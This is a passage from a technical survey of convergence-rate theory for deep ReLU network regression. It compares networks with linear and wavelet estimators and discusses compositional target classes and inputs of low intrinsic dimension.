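The hard functions change with n because the bumps shrink as data accumulate, so no single f0 has to be hard at every sample size. For any one f0, a method that ignores the data and returns f0 has no error. The hard functions are also unusual because knowing their values in one cell does not help predict their values in any other. If a natural function has some regularity that links distant regions, the proof does not rule out a method that exploits it.

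The constants in a lower bound can be as loose as those in an upper bound. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, the bump can be the distance to the nearest face of the cell. With two cells per axis, σ = 1 and 90,000 examples, the argument above then shows only that any method's worst-case excess risk is at least 0.000015. The explicit upper bound for the same class is vacuous at this sample size. The theorems establish how the worst-case error scales with n, but here its actual size could be anywhere in a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

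Schmidt-Hieber also uses the lower bound to show how large networks must be to approximate every β-smooth function to accuracy ε. If networks that were too small could do this, empirical risk minimisation over them would beat the minimax rate, which is impossible. With weights of at most 1 and depth L, a network therefore needs at least about ε^(-d/β)/(L log(1/ε)) non-zero parameters. If its depth is proportional to its number of parameters, this bound becomes about ε^(-d/(2β)), with the same exponent that Yarotsky found by a different method.

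### The older methods

Imaizumi and Fukumizu (2018) point out in *Deep Neural Networks Learn Non-Smooth Functions Effectively* that kernel methods, Gaussian processes and series estimators also attain the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)) on smooth functions. Splines do too, so the fact that networks are optimal on these classes is not a reason to prefer them. An argument for networks requires a class of functions on which they are fast and the older methods provably are not.

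Most of the older methods are linear estimators, which predict with a weighted sum of the responses:

f̂(x) = Y₁φ₁(x) + … + Yₙφₙ(x).

The weights φᵢ(x) may depend on all the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ but not on the responses. Kernel smoothing, splines, kernel ridge regression, Gaussian process regression and least squares with fixed basis functions all have this form. The fitted curve can be highly nonlinear in x, since "linear" means only that the estimate is linear in the responses.

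### Wavelets and a diagonal wave

Schmidt-Hieber's example is f0(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is a function of one variable with smoothness α ≤ 1. This f0 varies only along the diagonal of the cube. A wavelet series represents it as a sum of waves. Each wave is a product of d one-variable waves and is zero outside a box with sides parallel to the axes. The wavelet estimator estimates each coefficient by an average over the data, then keeps some and sets the rest to zero.

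With σ = 1, each estimated coefficient has a variance of at least 1/n. Keeping a coefficient therefore costs at least 1/n, and dropping it costs its true square. For uniform inputs these costs simply add up, so the excess risk is at least the sum of

min(1/n, coefficient²)

over all coefficients, even for the best possible choice of which to keep.

To make this sum large, let h be a zigzag with teeth about 2^(-j) wide and 2^(-jα) high. The zigzag repeats along the diagonal, so a fixed fraction of the roughly 2^(jd) boxes of side 2^(-j) contain exactly the same piece of it. The squared coefficients for these boxes are all equal, at about 2^(-j(2α+d)). Now choose j to make this 1/n. Each of these coefficients then costs 1/n whether the estimator keeps it or not, and there are about n^(d/(2α+d)) of them. The total is of order

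n^(-2α/(2α+d)).

So the wavelet estimator has to estimate the same number over and over again, once for each box. A network can add up the inputs in its first layer, which leaves only the one-variable function h. Its rate is n^(-2α/(2α+1)) up to a factor of log³ n, provided that its empirical risk is within about that amount of the minimum. (The general theory of such compositions has its own section.)

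For α = 1 and d = 10, the rate is n^(-1/6) for wavelets and n^(-2/3) for a network. Going by these powers alone, halving the error takes 64 times as much data with wavelets and 2.8 times as much with a network. At a million examples, the powers are 0.1 and 0.0001. But the network's bound also includes a factor of log³ n, which is about 2,600 at that sample size and raises the bound to 0.26, above the wavelet figure. If all constants equal 1, the network's bound is smaller only above about 24 million examples. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that the logarithms are an artefact of the proof.

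The theorem applies to this kind of wavelet basis, not to linear estimators in general. A kernel smoother applied to the single number x₁ + … + x_d is also linear, and it attains the rate n^(-2α/(2α+1)), but it requires someone to supply the right direction in advance, which a network does not.

### Why linear estimators cannot exploit a simple class

Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, prove a limit that applies to linear estimators of every kind. The error of such an estimator at a point x is

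Σ f0(Xᵢ)φᵢ(x) − f0(x) + Σ ξᵢφᵢ(x).

If f0 is the average of two functions f and g, then for the same inputs and noise, a linear estimator's error is the average of its errors for f and for g. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the excess risk for (f + g)/2 is at most the average of the excess risks for f and g. A linear estimator therefore has the same worst-case excess risk over a class as over its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of functions in the class.

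This is a weakness because the convex hull can be far richer than the original class. One example is the class of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that are constant except for one jump. Averages of many such functions with different jump points can approximate any function of bounded total variation, meaning one whose rises and falls add up to a limited amount. Linear estimators cannot beat the rate n^(-1/2) on that larger class, so they cannot beat it on single-jump functions either.

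A kernel smoother illustrates where the n^(-1/2) comes from. Averaging over a window of width w blurs the jump over a distance of about w, which adds about w to the excess risk, and the noise adds about 1/(nw). The sum is smallest at w = n^(-1/2), where it is about 2n^(-1/2). The best-fitting deep network avoids this blurring by estimating where the jump is. Hayakawa and Suzuki show that deep networks reach n^(-1) up to a factor of (log n)³, and no method can do better than a constant times n^(-1).

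### Jumps along a surface

In several dimensions a function can jump along a whole surface, as brightness does at the outline of an object in a photograph. Imaizumi and Fukumizu's 2018 paper considers functions that have smoothness β within each of several pieces and may jump between them. Each boundary is the graph of a function b of d − 1 variables, with its own smoothness γ. Networks attain the rate

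max( n^(-2β/(2β+d)), n^(-γ/(γ+d−1)) )

up to logarithms, and the paper proves a matching lower bound for all methods.

The second term comes from error in locating the boundary. If the network's boundary is off by δ, its output is wrong by a fixed amount on a strip of thickness δ, which adds about δ to the excess risk. A network with P parameters can reduce δ to about P^(-γ/(d−1)), but estimating those parameters from n observations adds about P/n to the risk. Choosing P to balance these two contributions gives the exponent γ/(γ+d−1).

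The network's advantage is that it can compute the jump in two stages. It first computes x_d − b(x₁, …, x_(d−1)), a smooth function that is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. It then turns this function into a jump with a steep ramp made of two ReLU units. Approximating the discontinuous function therefore takes a network hardly larger than approximating the smooth function b does.

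*Advantage of Deep Neural Networks for Estimating Functions with Singularity on Hypersurfaces* (Imaizumi and Fukumizu, 2020) adds a lower bound of n^(-γ/(2γ+d−1)) for linear estimators. This bound shrinks more slowly than n^(-1/2) however smooth the boundary is. Comparing exponents shows that networks are strictly faster whenever γ(d − 2β) < 2β(d − 1). The table gives the rates for β = γ = 2 and their values at a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

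| Input variables d | Networks | Lower bound for linear estimators | Values at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(-2/3) | n^(-2/5) | 0.0001 and 0.004 |
| 10 | n^(-2/11) | n^(-2/13) | 0.08 and 0.12 |
| 100 | n^(-2/101) | n^(-2/103) | 0.761 and 0.765 |

The gap is large for two-dimensional inputs but almost disappears at d = 100, because no method can feasibly find a boundary in 100 dimensions. A method that handles jumps well therefore still suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

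Choosing a kernel method's bandwidth by cross-validation makes the estimator nonlinear, because the chosen bandwidth depends on the responses. The 2020 paper argues that this does not help, since the estimator still does no better than it would with the ideal bandwidth. The blurring calculation supports this for a single jump, where the error is at least about 2n^(-1/2) for every window width.

The 2018 paper also includes a small simulation, in which the target function jumps along a straight line across the unit square, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sample size runs from 100 to 1,500. A ReLU network with three hidden layers of three units each had a lower average error than two kernel methods and a trigonometric series at every sample size. This is an easy case for a network, because a single unit in the first layer can represent a straight boundary exactly. Even so,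 Imaizumi and Fukumizu trained the network, which has only 37 parameters, from 100 random starting points to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum.

### Roughness in unknown places

A function can also be smooth in most places and rough in a few. Besov spaces describe such functions with an index s for the amount of smoothness and an index p for how roughness is averaged over the domain. When p is below 2, a function may be much rougher in small regions than elsewhere. For functions of one variable, Hayakawa and Suzuki cite a network rate of n^(-2s/(2s+1)), up to logarithms, which Suzuki proved in 2019. They set it against a lower bound for linear estimators by Donoho and Johnstone from 1998:

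n^(-2v/(2v+1)), where v = s + 1/2 − 1/p.

With s = p = 1, networks reach the rate n^(-2/3), while linear estimators cannot beat n^(-1/2). A linear estimator sets the amount of smoothing at each point without using the responses, so it either blurs the rough parts of the function or lets noise through in the smooth parts.

Hayakawa and Suzuki attribute this gap, too, to the class not being convex. That cannot be the whole explanation, because for p ≥ 1 the Besov classes in question are convex. An older argument by Donoho and colleagues, which they also mention, does cover this case. Suppose that an estimator multiplies each noisy wavelet coefficient by a factor c chosen in advance. If the true coefficient is θ and the noise has variance 1/n, the expected squared error is

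(1 − c)²θ² + c²/n.

This depends on θ only through θ², and linearly. The estimator therefore does no better on the original class than on the larger class obtained by averaging squared coefficients. Suppose N functions each have a single nonzero coefficient, equal to 1, all in different positions. Averaging their squared coefficients and taking square roots gives a function with N coefficients of size 1/√N. This function is no harder for the estimator than the worst of the originals, so the estimator gains nothing from each original having only one nonzero coefficient.

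Hayakawa and Suzuki build sparsity explicitly into their own classes, because a few large wavelet coefficients are enough to reconstruct a natural image well. They assume that the i-th largest coefficient is at most a constant times i^(-1/p), with p < 1. For a broad range of wavelets, networks reach n^(-2a/(2a+1)) up to logarithms, where a = 1/p − 1/2, while linear estimators cannot beat n^(-1/2). At p = 1/2 the network rate is n^(-3/4), and the gap widens as p falls. The convex-hull theorem does apply here, because averages of sparse functions are not sparse. For the same p, the linear rate can become arbitrarily slow if large coefficients are allowed far out in the series, but Hayakawa and Suzuki have no network rate for that case.

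### How much this says in favour of networks

These comparisons are all with linear estimators or fixed bases, but older statistics also has nonlinear methods. Donoho and Johnstone's work on Besov spaces made the case for wavelet thresholding, which keeps only the coefficients that are large in the data and attains the optimal Besov rates up to logarithmic factors. Imaizumi and Fukumizu's 2020 paper also proves that wavelet and curvelet series are suboptimal for functions with jumps, even though curvelets were designed for curved edges. But the estimators in those theorems keep every coefficient up to a certain scale instead of selecting the large ones. For functions like h(x₁ + … + x_d), Schmidt-Hieber cites a 2007 result by Horowitz and Mammen, whose estimator attains the one-dimensional rate without a neural network. Their result holds in a more general model, for whole-number smoothness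 of at least 2. Imaizumi and Fukumizu say explicitly in 2018 that they do not claim every other method falls short.

Neural networks do well on all of these classes, whereas thresholding and single-direction models each suit one kind of structure. But in these theorems the network's size depends on β, γ or p, which nobody knows in practice.

The theorems also assume an exact empirical risk minimiser. An optimisation error of Δ adds Δ to the bound in Imaizumi and Fukumizu's 2020 paper. In the two-dimensional row of the table, a Δ of 0.004 is enough to cancel the whole guaranteed advantage. Finding the minimum may be hard, since the ramps that produce jumps need very large weights. The theorem lets the weights grow like a power of n, but Schmidt-Hieber notes that trained weights usually stay small. Ghorbani and colleagues' trained networks had difficulty with a target of just the kind on which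 networks beat wavelets in theory.

The networks that outperform the older methods are not overparameterised either. With β = γ = 2, d = 2 and a million examples, the theorem requires about n^(1/3) non-zero parameters, which is 100 before constants and logarithms. A very wide network trained in the kernel regime is a linear estimator, apart from a term that depends only on its starting weights. It therefore cannot converge faster than n^(-1/2) on a function with a single jump, whatever its size.

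## Faster rates when the target is composed of simple functions

Deep networks can learn h(x₁ + … + x_d) quickly because the function can be computed in two easy steps, summing the inputs and applying the one-variable function h. Schmidt-Hieber's main theorem extends this to a large family of functions computed in steps. The rate then depends on the hardest step, and its exponent does not depend on the number of input variables.

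### The composition class

The family contains every function of the form

f0 = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0,

where ∘ means that each function acts on the output of the one to its right. The function g_i takes d_i numbers and returns d_(i+1) numbers. A separate component function produces each of these outputs. It has smoothness β_i and depends on at most t_i of the d_i numbers.

For example, f0 could be a binary tree on 64 inputs. The first level combines the inputs in pairs and returns 32 numbers, the second returns 16, and so on until the sixth returns one. The tree has 63 components, each a function of two variables, so every t_i is 2. If the components are all Lipschitz, every β_i is 1, and approximating one of them to within ε takes about ε^(-2) parameters. For ε = 0.1, that is about 6,300 parameters for all 63 components. Approximating f0 as an arbitrary Lipschitz function of 64 variables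 takes about 10^64.

An error in one component passes through all the components above it. Suppose that a component's output changes by at most K times the largest change in its inputs, and that every component is off by at most δ. The total error is then at most δ(1 + K + … + K⁵), or 6δ for K = 1 and 63δ for K = 2. Rough components do more harm. With smoothness 1/2, an input error of δ can become an output error of order √δ, which affects the rate as well as the constant. Smoothness above 1 brings no matching benefit, because even a very smooth function passes on an error of order δ. Schmidt-Hieber therefore defines the effective smoothness of step i as

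β_i* = β_i × min(β_(i+1), 1) × … × min(β_q, 1),

and the rate as

φ_n = the largest of n^(-2β_i*/(2β_i*+t_i)) over i = 0, …, q.

In the tree, every β_i* is 1 and the rate φ_n is n^(-1/2). For Lipschitz functions of 64 variables without this structure, the rate is n^(-1/33). With a million examples, the two rates are 0.001 and about 0.66, ignoring constants.

A function usually has many representations of this kind, and the fastest rate among them applies. In an additive model, the final sum depends on all d variables but doesn't slow the rate, because a sum is infinitely smooth. If the one-variable functions have smoothness β, the rate is n^(-2β/(2β+1)). Applying an unknown curve h to the sum can slow it. With β = 2 and smoothness 1/2 for h, the effective smoothness of the inner functions falls to 2 × 1/2 = 1, which would still allow n^(-2/3), but estimating h limits the rate to n^(-1/2).

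Small values of t_i give a fast rate only if the component functions are also smooth. Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in the 1950s that every continuous function of d variables is a composition of sums and one-variable functions. If those one-variable functions were always smooth, networks could learn every Lipschitz function at a fast rate, which would contradict the lower bound of n^(-2/(2+d)). So in the worst case, some of them must have effective smoothness as low as 1/d.

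### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem is about ReLU networks whose weights and biases all lie between −1 and 1. It requires four things:

- The bound on the network's output is at least 1 and at least as large as the constant that bounds the components.
- The depth L is at least a certain multiple of log n and at most of order nφ_n.
- Every hidden layer has a width of at least order nφ_n.
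- The number of non-zero weights and biases is of order nφ_n log n.

With L of order log n, the expected excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is then at most a constant times φ_n log³ n. In the tree example, the original condition requires about 359 layers for a million training examples. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in *Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*, replaced it with a condition that is weaker in many cases and requires about 269 layers here.

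Schmidt-Hieber also proves that no method can achieve a faster rate than φ_n over the class, provided that no component depends on more variables than any earlier step receives. The proof puts a grid of bumps, like the one used for the classical lower bound, into the hardest component and keeps the other components simple. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by logarithmic factors, but these are large. For the tree, n^(-1/2) log³ n stays above 1 until n reaches about 24 million.

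### Why imperfect training appears in both bounds

The theorem also covers networks that do not minimise the empirical risk exactly. Let Δ_n be the expected optimisation error of the fitted network. The proof shows that

Δ_n/4 − τ ≤ expected excess risk ≤ 4 × approximation error + 4Δ_n + τ,

where τ is a statistical term of order φ_n L log² n.

In the familiar upper bound, poor training adds to the error. The lower bound holds because sparse networks have too few active weights to fit much noise, so the lowest empirical risk in the class is never far below that of f0. A network with a small excess risk has an empirical risk close to that of f0, which must therefore also be close to the minimum. If Δ_n is 0.1 and τ is 0.01, the excess risk is at least 0.015, regardless of other aspects of the training.

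This reasoning fails for networks that can interpolate. Their lowest empirical risk is zero, while that of f0 is about σ², so by this measure f0 would count as badly trained even though its excess risk is zero. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to four published comments on the paper, Schmidt-Hieber (2020) accepts that Δ_n no longer determines the error once the training error reaches zero.

### Potential and active parameters

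If the unspecified constants are all taken as 1, the network in the tree example needs 269 layers of 1,000 units for a million training examples. It has about 270 million potential parameters, but only about 13,800 of them are allowed to be non-zero, so at least 255,000 of the 269,000 units receive no input. The network is overparameterised by definition, but deleting the idle units would leave far fewer parameters than training examples.

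The spare units let the estimator choose among structures. The correct grouping of inputs is not given in advance, and there are about 10^70 ways to arrange 64 inputs in a balanced binary tree. Not knowing the arrangement adds little to the error bound, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 161, or 0.00016 per example. However, the theorem assumes that the minimiser has in effect tried every arrangement, which is impossible in practice. It does not address whether gradient descent finds a suitable sparse network.

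The right number of active weights depends on φ_n, which nobody knows in practice. Schmidt-Hieber thinks a penalty on the number of non-zero weights would probably select the right number automatically, but does not prove this. The paper also leaves weight decay, the penalty on weight size that practitioners actually use, to future work.

### Dropping sparsity

Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*, independently proved a similar result for smooth, S-shaped activation functions. They assume that the functions composing the target all have the same smoothness β and depend on at most d* variables each, and they obtain the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d*)) up to a factor of log³ n. Earlier work had covered only β ≤ 1, which for d* = 5 gives n^(-2/7) at best. Bauer and Kohler's networks are sparse too, with connections that mirror the target's structure.

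They also tested these networks on simulated data. For a composite target with ten inputs and 200 examples at the lower of two noise levels, the structured network's median error was 3.4 per cent of the error of a constant prediction, compared with 24 per cent for the best competitor, a fully connected network with one hidden layer. On an additive target at the higher noise level, the structured network did worse, with 10 per cent against 2.4 per cent for the fully connected one. The built-in structure therefore helped a lot when it suited the target, but it could also hurt. On another target, the structured network's error fell roughly like n^(-1.28) between 100 and 560 examples. This is faster than any rate in the theory, none of which is faster than 1/n, so samples this small cannot test the predicted exponent.

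Kohler and Langer (2021), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fully Connected Deep Neural Network Regression Estimates*, show that sparsity is unnecessary by obtaining the rate φ_n, up to a factor of (log n)⁶, for fully connected ReLU networks. Their composition class is slightly more general because components at the same level may differ in smoothness and number of variables, but every component must have smoothness of at least 1. The table gives the sizes required for the binary tree, without constants.

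| Network | Depth | Width | Non-zero parameters allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber, sparse | log n | at least n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) log n |
| Kohler and Langer, wide | log n | n^(1/4) | n^(1/2) log n |
| Kohler and Langer, deep | n^(1/4) log n | constant | n^(1/4) log n |

For large n, both fully connected networks have fewer parameters than examples. Removing the sparsity condition has therefore removed the overparameterisation as well.

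The explicit construction behind the wide network has large constants. With a million examples, it needs about 1.2 million units per layer for the tree, and its parameter count does not fall below the sample size n until n is about 5 × 10^22. Kohler and Langer did not try to keep these constants small.

Schmidt-Hieber objects to the deep version because very deep networks reach their best accuracy only if their weights depend discontinuously on the target, which might make training unstable. The wide version avoids this discontinuity because its weights store derivatives of the components, which vary continuously with the target.

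Two other papers extend the results for fully connected networks. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network* (2020) covers smooth activation functions. In *Robust Nonparametric Regression Based on Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Chen (2023) replaces least squares with an estimator that tolerates some corrupted data.

### The dispute over constants and sparsity

Ghorbani and colleagues object that the theorem's constants may grow rapidly with d. The proof's need for about d^d examples in the additive model comes from its approximation of single components, which works only if

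n ≥ (β_i + 1)^(2β_i*+t_i) for every i.

For the binary tree, this condition requires only 16 examples, but it becomes impossible to meet when a component depends on many variables, as the final sum in an additive model does. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest adding the terms in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, which turns the sum into a binary tree.

In reply, Schmidt-Hieber proposes a different fix, which builds a separate small network for each of the d one-variable functions and adds their outputs. He states that the bound then grows only linearly in d. His sketch seems to give slightly faster growth, because the theorem squares the approximation error. For β = 1 and a target of fixed size, balancing the terms gives d^(4/3). This still fully answers the d^d objection for additive models, but the theorem's constants for general compositions remain unspecified.

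Schmidt-Hieber's reply on sparsity is weaker. Ghorbani and colleagues had found no sparsity in the trained weights of VGG-19, and he points to pruning methods that remove about 90 per cent of the weights in fully connected layers with no loss of performance. But VGG-19 has 123 million such weights, so removing 90 per cent would leave 12 million. That is ten times the number of training images, whereas the theorem requires far fewer active weights than training examples.

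Schmidt-Hieber also argues that regression with noise is harder than the image tasks that made deep learning well known. Most images have correct labels, so a network has little noise to remove, and much faster rates are possible if the classes are well separated. This may explain why the theory requires more data than practitioners need. It also means success on such images is poor evidence for a theorem about noisy regression.

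### Are real targets compositional?

The composition class closely resembles a deep network, so theorists may have chosen it to make networks look good. By Schmidt-Hieber's account, another commentator, Gitta Kutyniok, stressed that the class of targets should be independent of the method. Schmidt-Hieber answers that composition is a basic operation and that the class includes models statisticians had long studied, such as additive models. The original paper calls it "conceivable" that many real problems have this structure. Bauer and Kohler have in mind complex technical systems, in which each module uses only a few quantities.

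Tomaso Poggio and Maia Fraser made the much stronger claim in 2024 that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many functions, each of which depends on at most a small constant number of variables. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) gives a proof. A polynomial-time computation translates into a circuit of polynomially many logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs. A ReLU network can reproduce such gates exactly. For two bits x and y, for instance, max(x + y − 1, 0) is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

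A circuit whose number of gates is polynomial in the input dimension d can still have far too many. For a colour image with 3,072 input variables, a circuit with d³ gates has 29 billion of them. The rate φ_n doesn't depend on this number, but the constant in the bound does, and the guarantee is vacuous until n is far larger than the number of gates that must be learned from the data.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) finds the idea worth further study but offers a counterexample from physics. It argues that the path of a mass under the gravity of several others does not come from a "few constituent functions, each depending on only a small subset of inputs". The counterexample fails under the formal definition. A simulation computes the path in small time steps, and the force on a mass in each step is a sum of pairwise attractions,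 so the function is compositionally sparse. The objection is stronger against the fast rates, because a long simulation composes thousands of steps and errors can grow at each one. If each step magnifies errors by 1 per cent, a thousand steps magnify an early error about 21,000 times.

Encryption relies on pseudorandom functions, which are compositionally sparse because anyone with the key can compute them quickly. If the key has 128 bits, about 128 one-bit outputs are usually enough to identify it, so an exact empirical risk minimiser would need very little data. But no practical method can predict such a function from examples, because that would break the encryption. Compositional sparsity therefore cannot explain why networks learn some targets and not others, since every efficiently computable function has it.

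*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) likewise distinguishes between representing a compositionally sparse function efficiently and learning it. It also discusses the idea that natural targets get their structure from physical processes, in which interactions are local and build up from one scale to the next. This would explain why the components depend on few variables, but not how smooth they are.

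The other concerns staircase functions, in which complicated terms build on simpler ones. An example is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. A learner can detect x₁ on its own, then x₁x₂, then the triple product. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone depends on the same three inputs, but no single input or pair of inputs carries any information about it.

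## Faster rates when the inputs have low intrinsic dimension

The curse of dimensionality arises when a network must approximate f0 in every cell of the input cube. But the excess risk is an average over the inputs that occur, so errors in cells that never receive an input do not increase it. Suppose there are ten input variables and every input lies on one circle of radius 1/2. A grid with ten cells per axis has ten billion cells, and the circle passes through at most about a hundred of them. A network that is accurate in those cells has a small excess risk whatever it computes elsewhere, even if f0 has no compositional structure.

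Images are the usual motivation for assuming low intrinsic dimension. Random pixel values almost never form a recognisable picture, and a photograph of an object changes gradually as the object turns or the light fades. If a few dozen such kinds of change account for most of the variety among images, then images with thousands of pixels have an intrinsic dimension of only a few dozen.

### Manifolds, reach and Minkowski dimension

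A manifold of dimension d_M is a set that looks like flat d_M-dimensional space near each of its points. A sphere, the surface of a ball, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. A chart is a piece of a manifold together with d_M coordinates that identify the points in it. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) covers the sphere with six charts, each a hemisphere. On the hemisphere with z > 0, x and y are enough to identify a point.

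The reach τ of a manifold is the largest distance such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has only one closest point on it. It is small when the manifold bends sharply or comes close to itself. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the circle. If a curve winds back and forth across a square in strands 0.01 apart, its reach is at most 0.005, because a point midway between two strands has two closest points. Covering this curve with boxes of side 0.1 takes as many boxes as covering the whole square, so its low dimension helps only at a much finer resolution, which takes more data.

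Minkowski dimension does not require the set to be smooth. It uses the covering number N(ε), which here means the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover a set of points. The Minkowski dimension is the limit of

log N(ε) / log(1/ε)

as ε shrinks to zero, so N(ε) grows roughly like 1/ε raised to that dimension. A line segment has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give the example of the Koch curve, a snowflake-like fractal with corners at every scale. The curve consists of four copies of itself, each a third of the size, so boxes a third as wide must be four times as numerous. Its dimension is log 4/log 3, or about 1.26. For a smooth manifold, the Minkowski dimension is simply d_M.

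### Inputs exactly on a manifold

Chen and colleagues prove that if every input lies on a compact manifold with positive reach, and f0 has smoothness β > 1 along it, then an empirical risk minimiser over suitable sparse ReLU networks has an expected excess risk of order

n^(-2β/(2β+d_M)) log³ n.

The exponent no longer depends on the number of input variables d. Schmidt-Hieber (2019) independently obtained the same rate under somewhat different conditions in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*. Jiao and colleagues later extended the result to fully connected networks and every β > 0, with a larger power of log n.

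If the smoothness is β = 2 and the intrinsic dimension is d_M = 30, a plausible figure for common image collections, the rate is n^(-4/34). Halving the error then requires 2^8.5, or about 360, times as much data. This is far less than the factor of 2^769 for a colour image with 3,072 variables when smoothness is the only assumption, but someone with a million examples would still need about 360 million.

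The proof by Chen and colleagues covers the manifold with balls of radius less than τ/2. Within one ball the manifold cannot fold back on itself, so projecting it onto the flat plane that touches it at the ball's centre gives every point its own d_M coordinates. The projection is linear, and a single layer can compute it exactly. Another part of the network calculates the squared distance from the input to each centre, using Yarotsky's squaring construction, and switches off the charts that do not contain the input. The rest is the familiar construction with local Taylor polynomials, but in d_M variables. To come within ε of f0, the network needs about

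ε^(-d_M/β) log(1/ε) + d log(1/ε) + d log d

parameters, up to constants. The input dimension d contributes only the last two terms, which come from reading the input and measuring distances.

Balancing the two errors as before gives a best network size of about n^(d_M/(2β+d_M)) parameters. In the example with β = 2, d_M = 30 and a million training examples, that is about 200,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, so these networks are again not overparameterised. They are also exact empirical risk minimisers, which Schmidt-Hieber describes as "extremely hard if not infeasible" to compute.

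Schmidt-Hieber's proof treats the problem as a composition of two steps. The first computes the coordinates of x on the manifold, and the second applies a function of d_M variables to them. The coordinate map depends on all d variables, so by the theory of compositions, it can be learned at the rate n^(-2γ/(2γ+d)) if it has smoothness γ. For this rate to be at least as fast as the second step's, γ must be at least βd/d_M. With 3,072 variables, β = 2 and d_M = 30, the coordinate map would need about 205 derivatives. Schmidt-Hieber assumes coordinates with derivatives of every order. The proof by Chen and colleagues avoids this condition by using linear projections.

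The geometry of the manifold remains in the constants. The bound by Jiao and colleagues grows only linearly with d, but it contains the factor (6/τ)^(2d_M). It should probably contain the square of the manifold's surface area as well, because the required network width is proportional to that area. The width formula includes

surface area × (6/τ)^d_M,

which is roughly the number of charts. For a 30-dimensional sphere of radius 1/2, this comes to about 7 × 10^19, although 62 hemispheres are enough to cover the sphere. The statistical term grows with the square of the width, so the bound is vacuous at any realistic sample size even for this very simple manifold.

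### Sets of low Minkowski dimension

Nakada and Imaizumi drop the requirement that the set of inputs be smooth. If the inputs lie in a set of Minkowski dimension below d_E, their theorem gives the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d_E)) up to a factor of log² n, with a network whose depth does not grow with n. Since a fractal has no tangent planes to project onto, the proof covers the set with about ε^(-d_E/β) small boxes and approximates the function on each box by a separate Taylor polynomial. Adding up all the pieces would count points near the edge of a box more than once, so the proof sorts the boxes into groups in which no two are close together, adds up the pieces within each group and takes the maximum over the groups.

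They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for the worst case over f0 and the input distribution. When d_E is a whole number, this follows from the classical lower bound, because the inputs could be spread evenly over a flat d_E-dimensional face of the cube. Some other sets of the same dimension may still be easier.

Nakada and Imaizumi describe the constants in their network size as polynomial in d, but the exponent includes the intrinsic dimension d_E. With 784 pixels and d_E = 30, the factor d^d_E is about 10^87. Jiao and colleagues reduce the dependence on d by random projection. A suitably scaled random linear map into d₀ dimensions multiplies the distance between any two points of the input set by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, as long as d₀ is at least a constant times d_E/δ². Different inputs therefore stay distinct, and a Lipschitz f0 becomes a function of the projected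 input whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1/(1 − δ) times as large. The first layers of the network compute the projection, and the rest approximate a function of d₀ variables. The convergence rate is slower because d₀ replaces d_E in its exponent.

### Inputs near a manifold

Real images contain slight random variation in every pixel, so at best they lie near a manifold. Minkowski dimension doesn't help here, because the region around a manifold has Minkowski dimension d no matter how thin it is. Jiao and colleagues point out that this region contains small d-dimensional balls, and covering a ball of radius a takes at least about (a/ε)^d boxes.

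Random projection still works here, with a larger target dimension. For inputs close enough to a manifold, Jiao and colleagues obtain the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d_δ)) up to logarithms, where d_δ is of order

d_M log(d/δ)/δ²

and δ can be any number between 0 and 1. A larger δ lowers the dimension, but it also multiplies the bound by (1 − δ)^(-2β). The table gives the results for β = 2, d_M = 30 and 3,072 input variables, with the unspecified constant in d_δ taken as 1.

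| Case | Dimension in the exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the manifold | 30 | 360 times as much |
| Near it, δ = 0.9 | 301 | about 10^23 times as much |
| Near it, δ = 0.5 | 1,047 | about 10^79 times as much |
| No structure | 3,072 | about 10^231 times as much |

Small departures from the manifold thus remove nearly all of the practical benefit, at least in this bound. Jiao and colleagues do not know the optimal rate near a manifold, so the true loss may be much smaller.

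Intuitively, variation much finer than the network can resolve should not matter at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, build this idea into the definition of dimension. They fix a box size r instead of letting it shrink to zero, and they allow the boxes to miss a region of small probability q. If N is the smallest number of boxes that will do, the dimension at that scale is log N/log(1/r). The excess risk of the minimiser is then at most of order

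q + r^(2β) + N/n,

up to logarithms and constants. The three terms come from the ignored region, the approximation error and the statistical error. More data make smaller boxes worthwhile, and the dimension usually rises as the boxes shrink. The effective dimension therefore grows with the sample size.

The main example is Gaussian inputs that vary in every direction, but by very different amounts. If the standard deviation in the i-th direction falls exponentially, like e^(-i), the effective dimension is of order √(log n), where n is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, that is 3.7 for a million examples and 5.3 for a trillion, however many input variables there are.

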